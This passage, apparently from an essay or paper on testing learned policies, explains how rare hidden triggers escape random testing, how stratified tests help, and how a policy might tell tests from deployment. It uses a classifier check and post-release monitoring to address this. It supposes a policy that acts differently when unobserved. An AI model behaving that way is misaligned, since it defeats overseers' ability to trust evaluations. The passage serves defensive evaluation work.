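Varying the test conditions helps reveal rare triggers and hidden incentives if the variation includes the feature that matters. If the trigger is one of a million equally likely phrases, random testing needs about three million episodes to have a 95% chance of using it at least once. Knowing something about the trigger greatly reduces that number. An engineer who suspects the robot behaves differently on night shifts can run half the tests at night and compare the old and new policies separately for night and day, so that the daytime results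 don't dilute a difference that appears at night.

The tests must also resemble deployment in every respect that the policy could use to tell them apart. Engineers can test this by training a classifier to separate test observations from deployment observations, much as Laidlaw and colleagues separate the visits of two policies. If the classifier can tell them apart, the policy might too. A policy more capable than the classifier might succeed even when the classifier fails, so high-risk deployments also need checks on real episodes after release.
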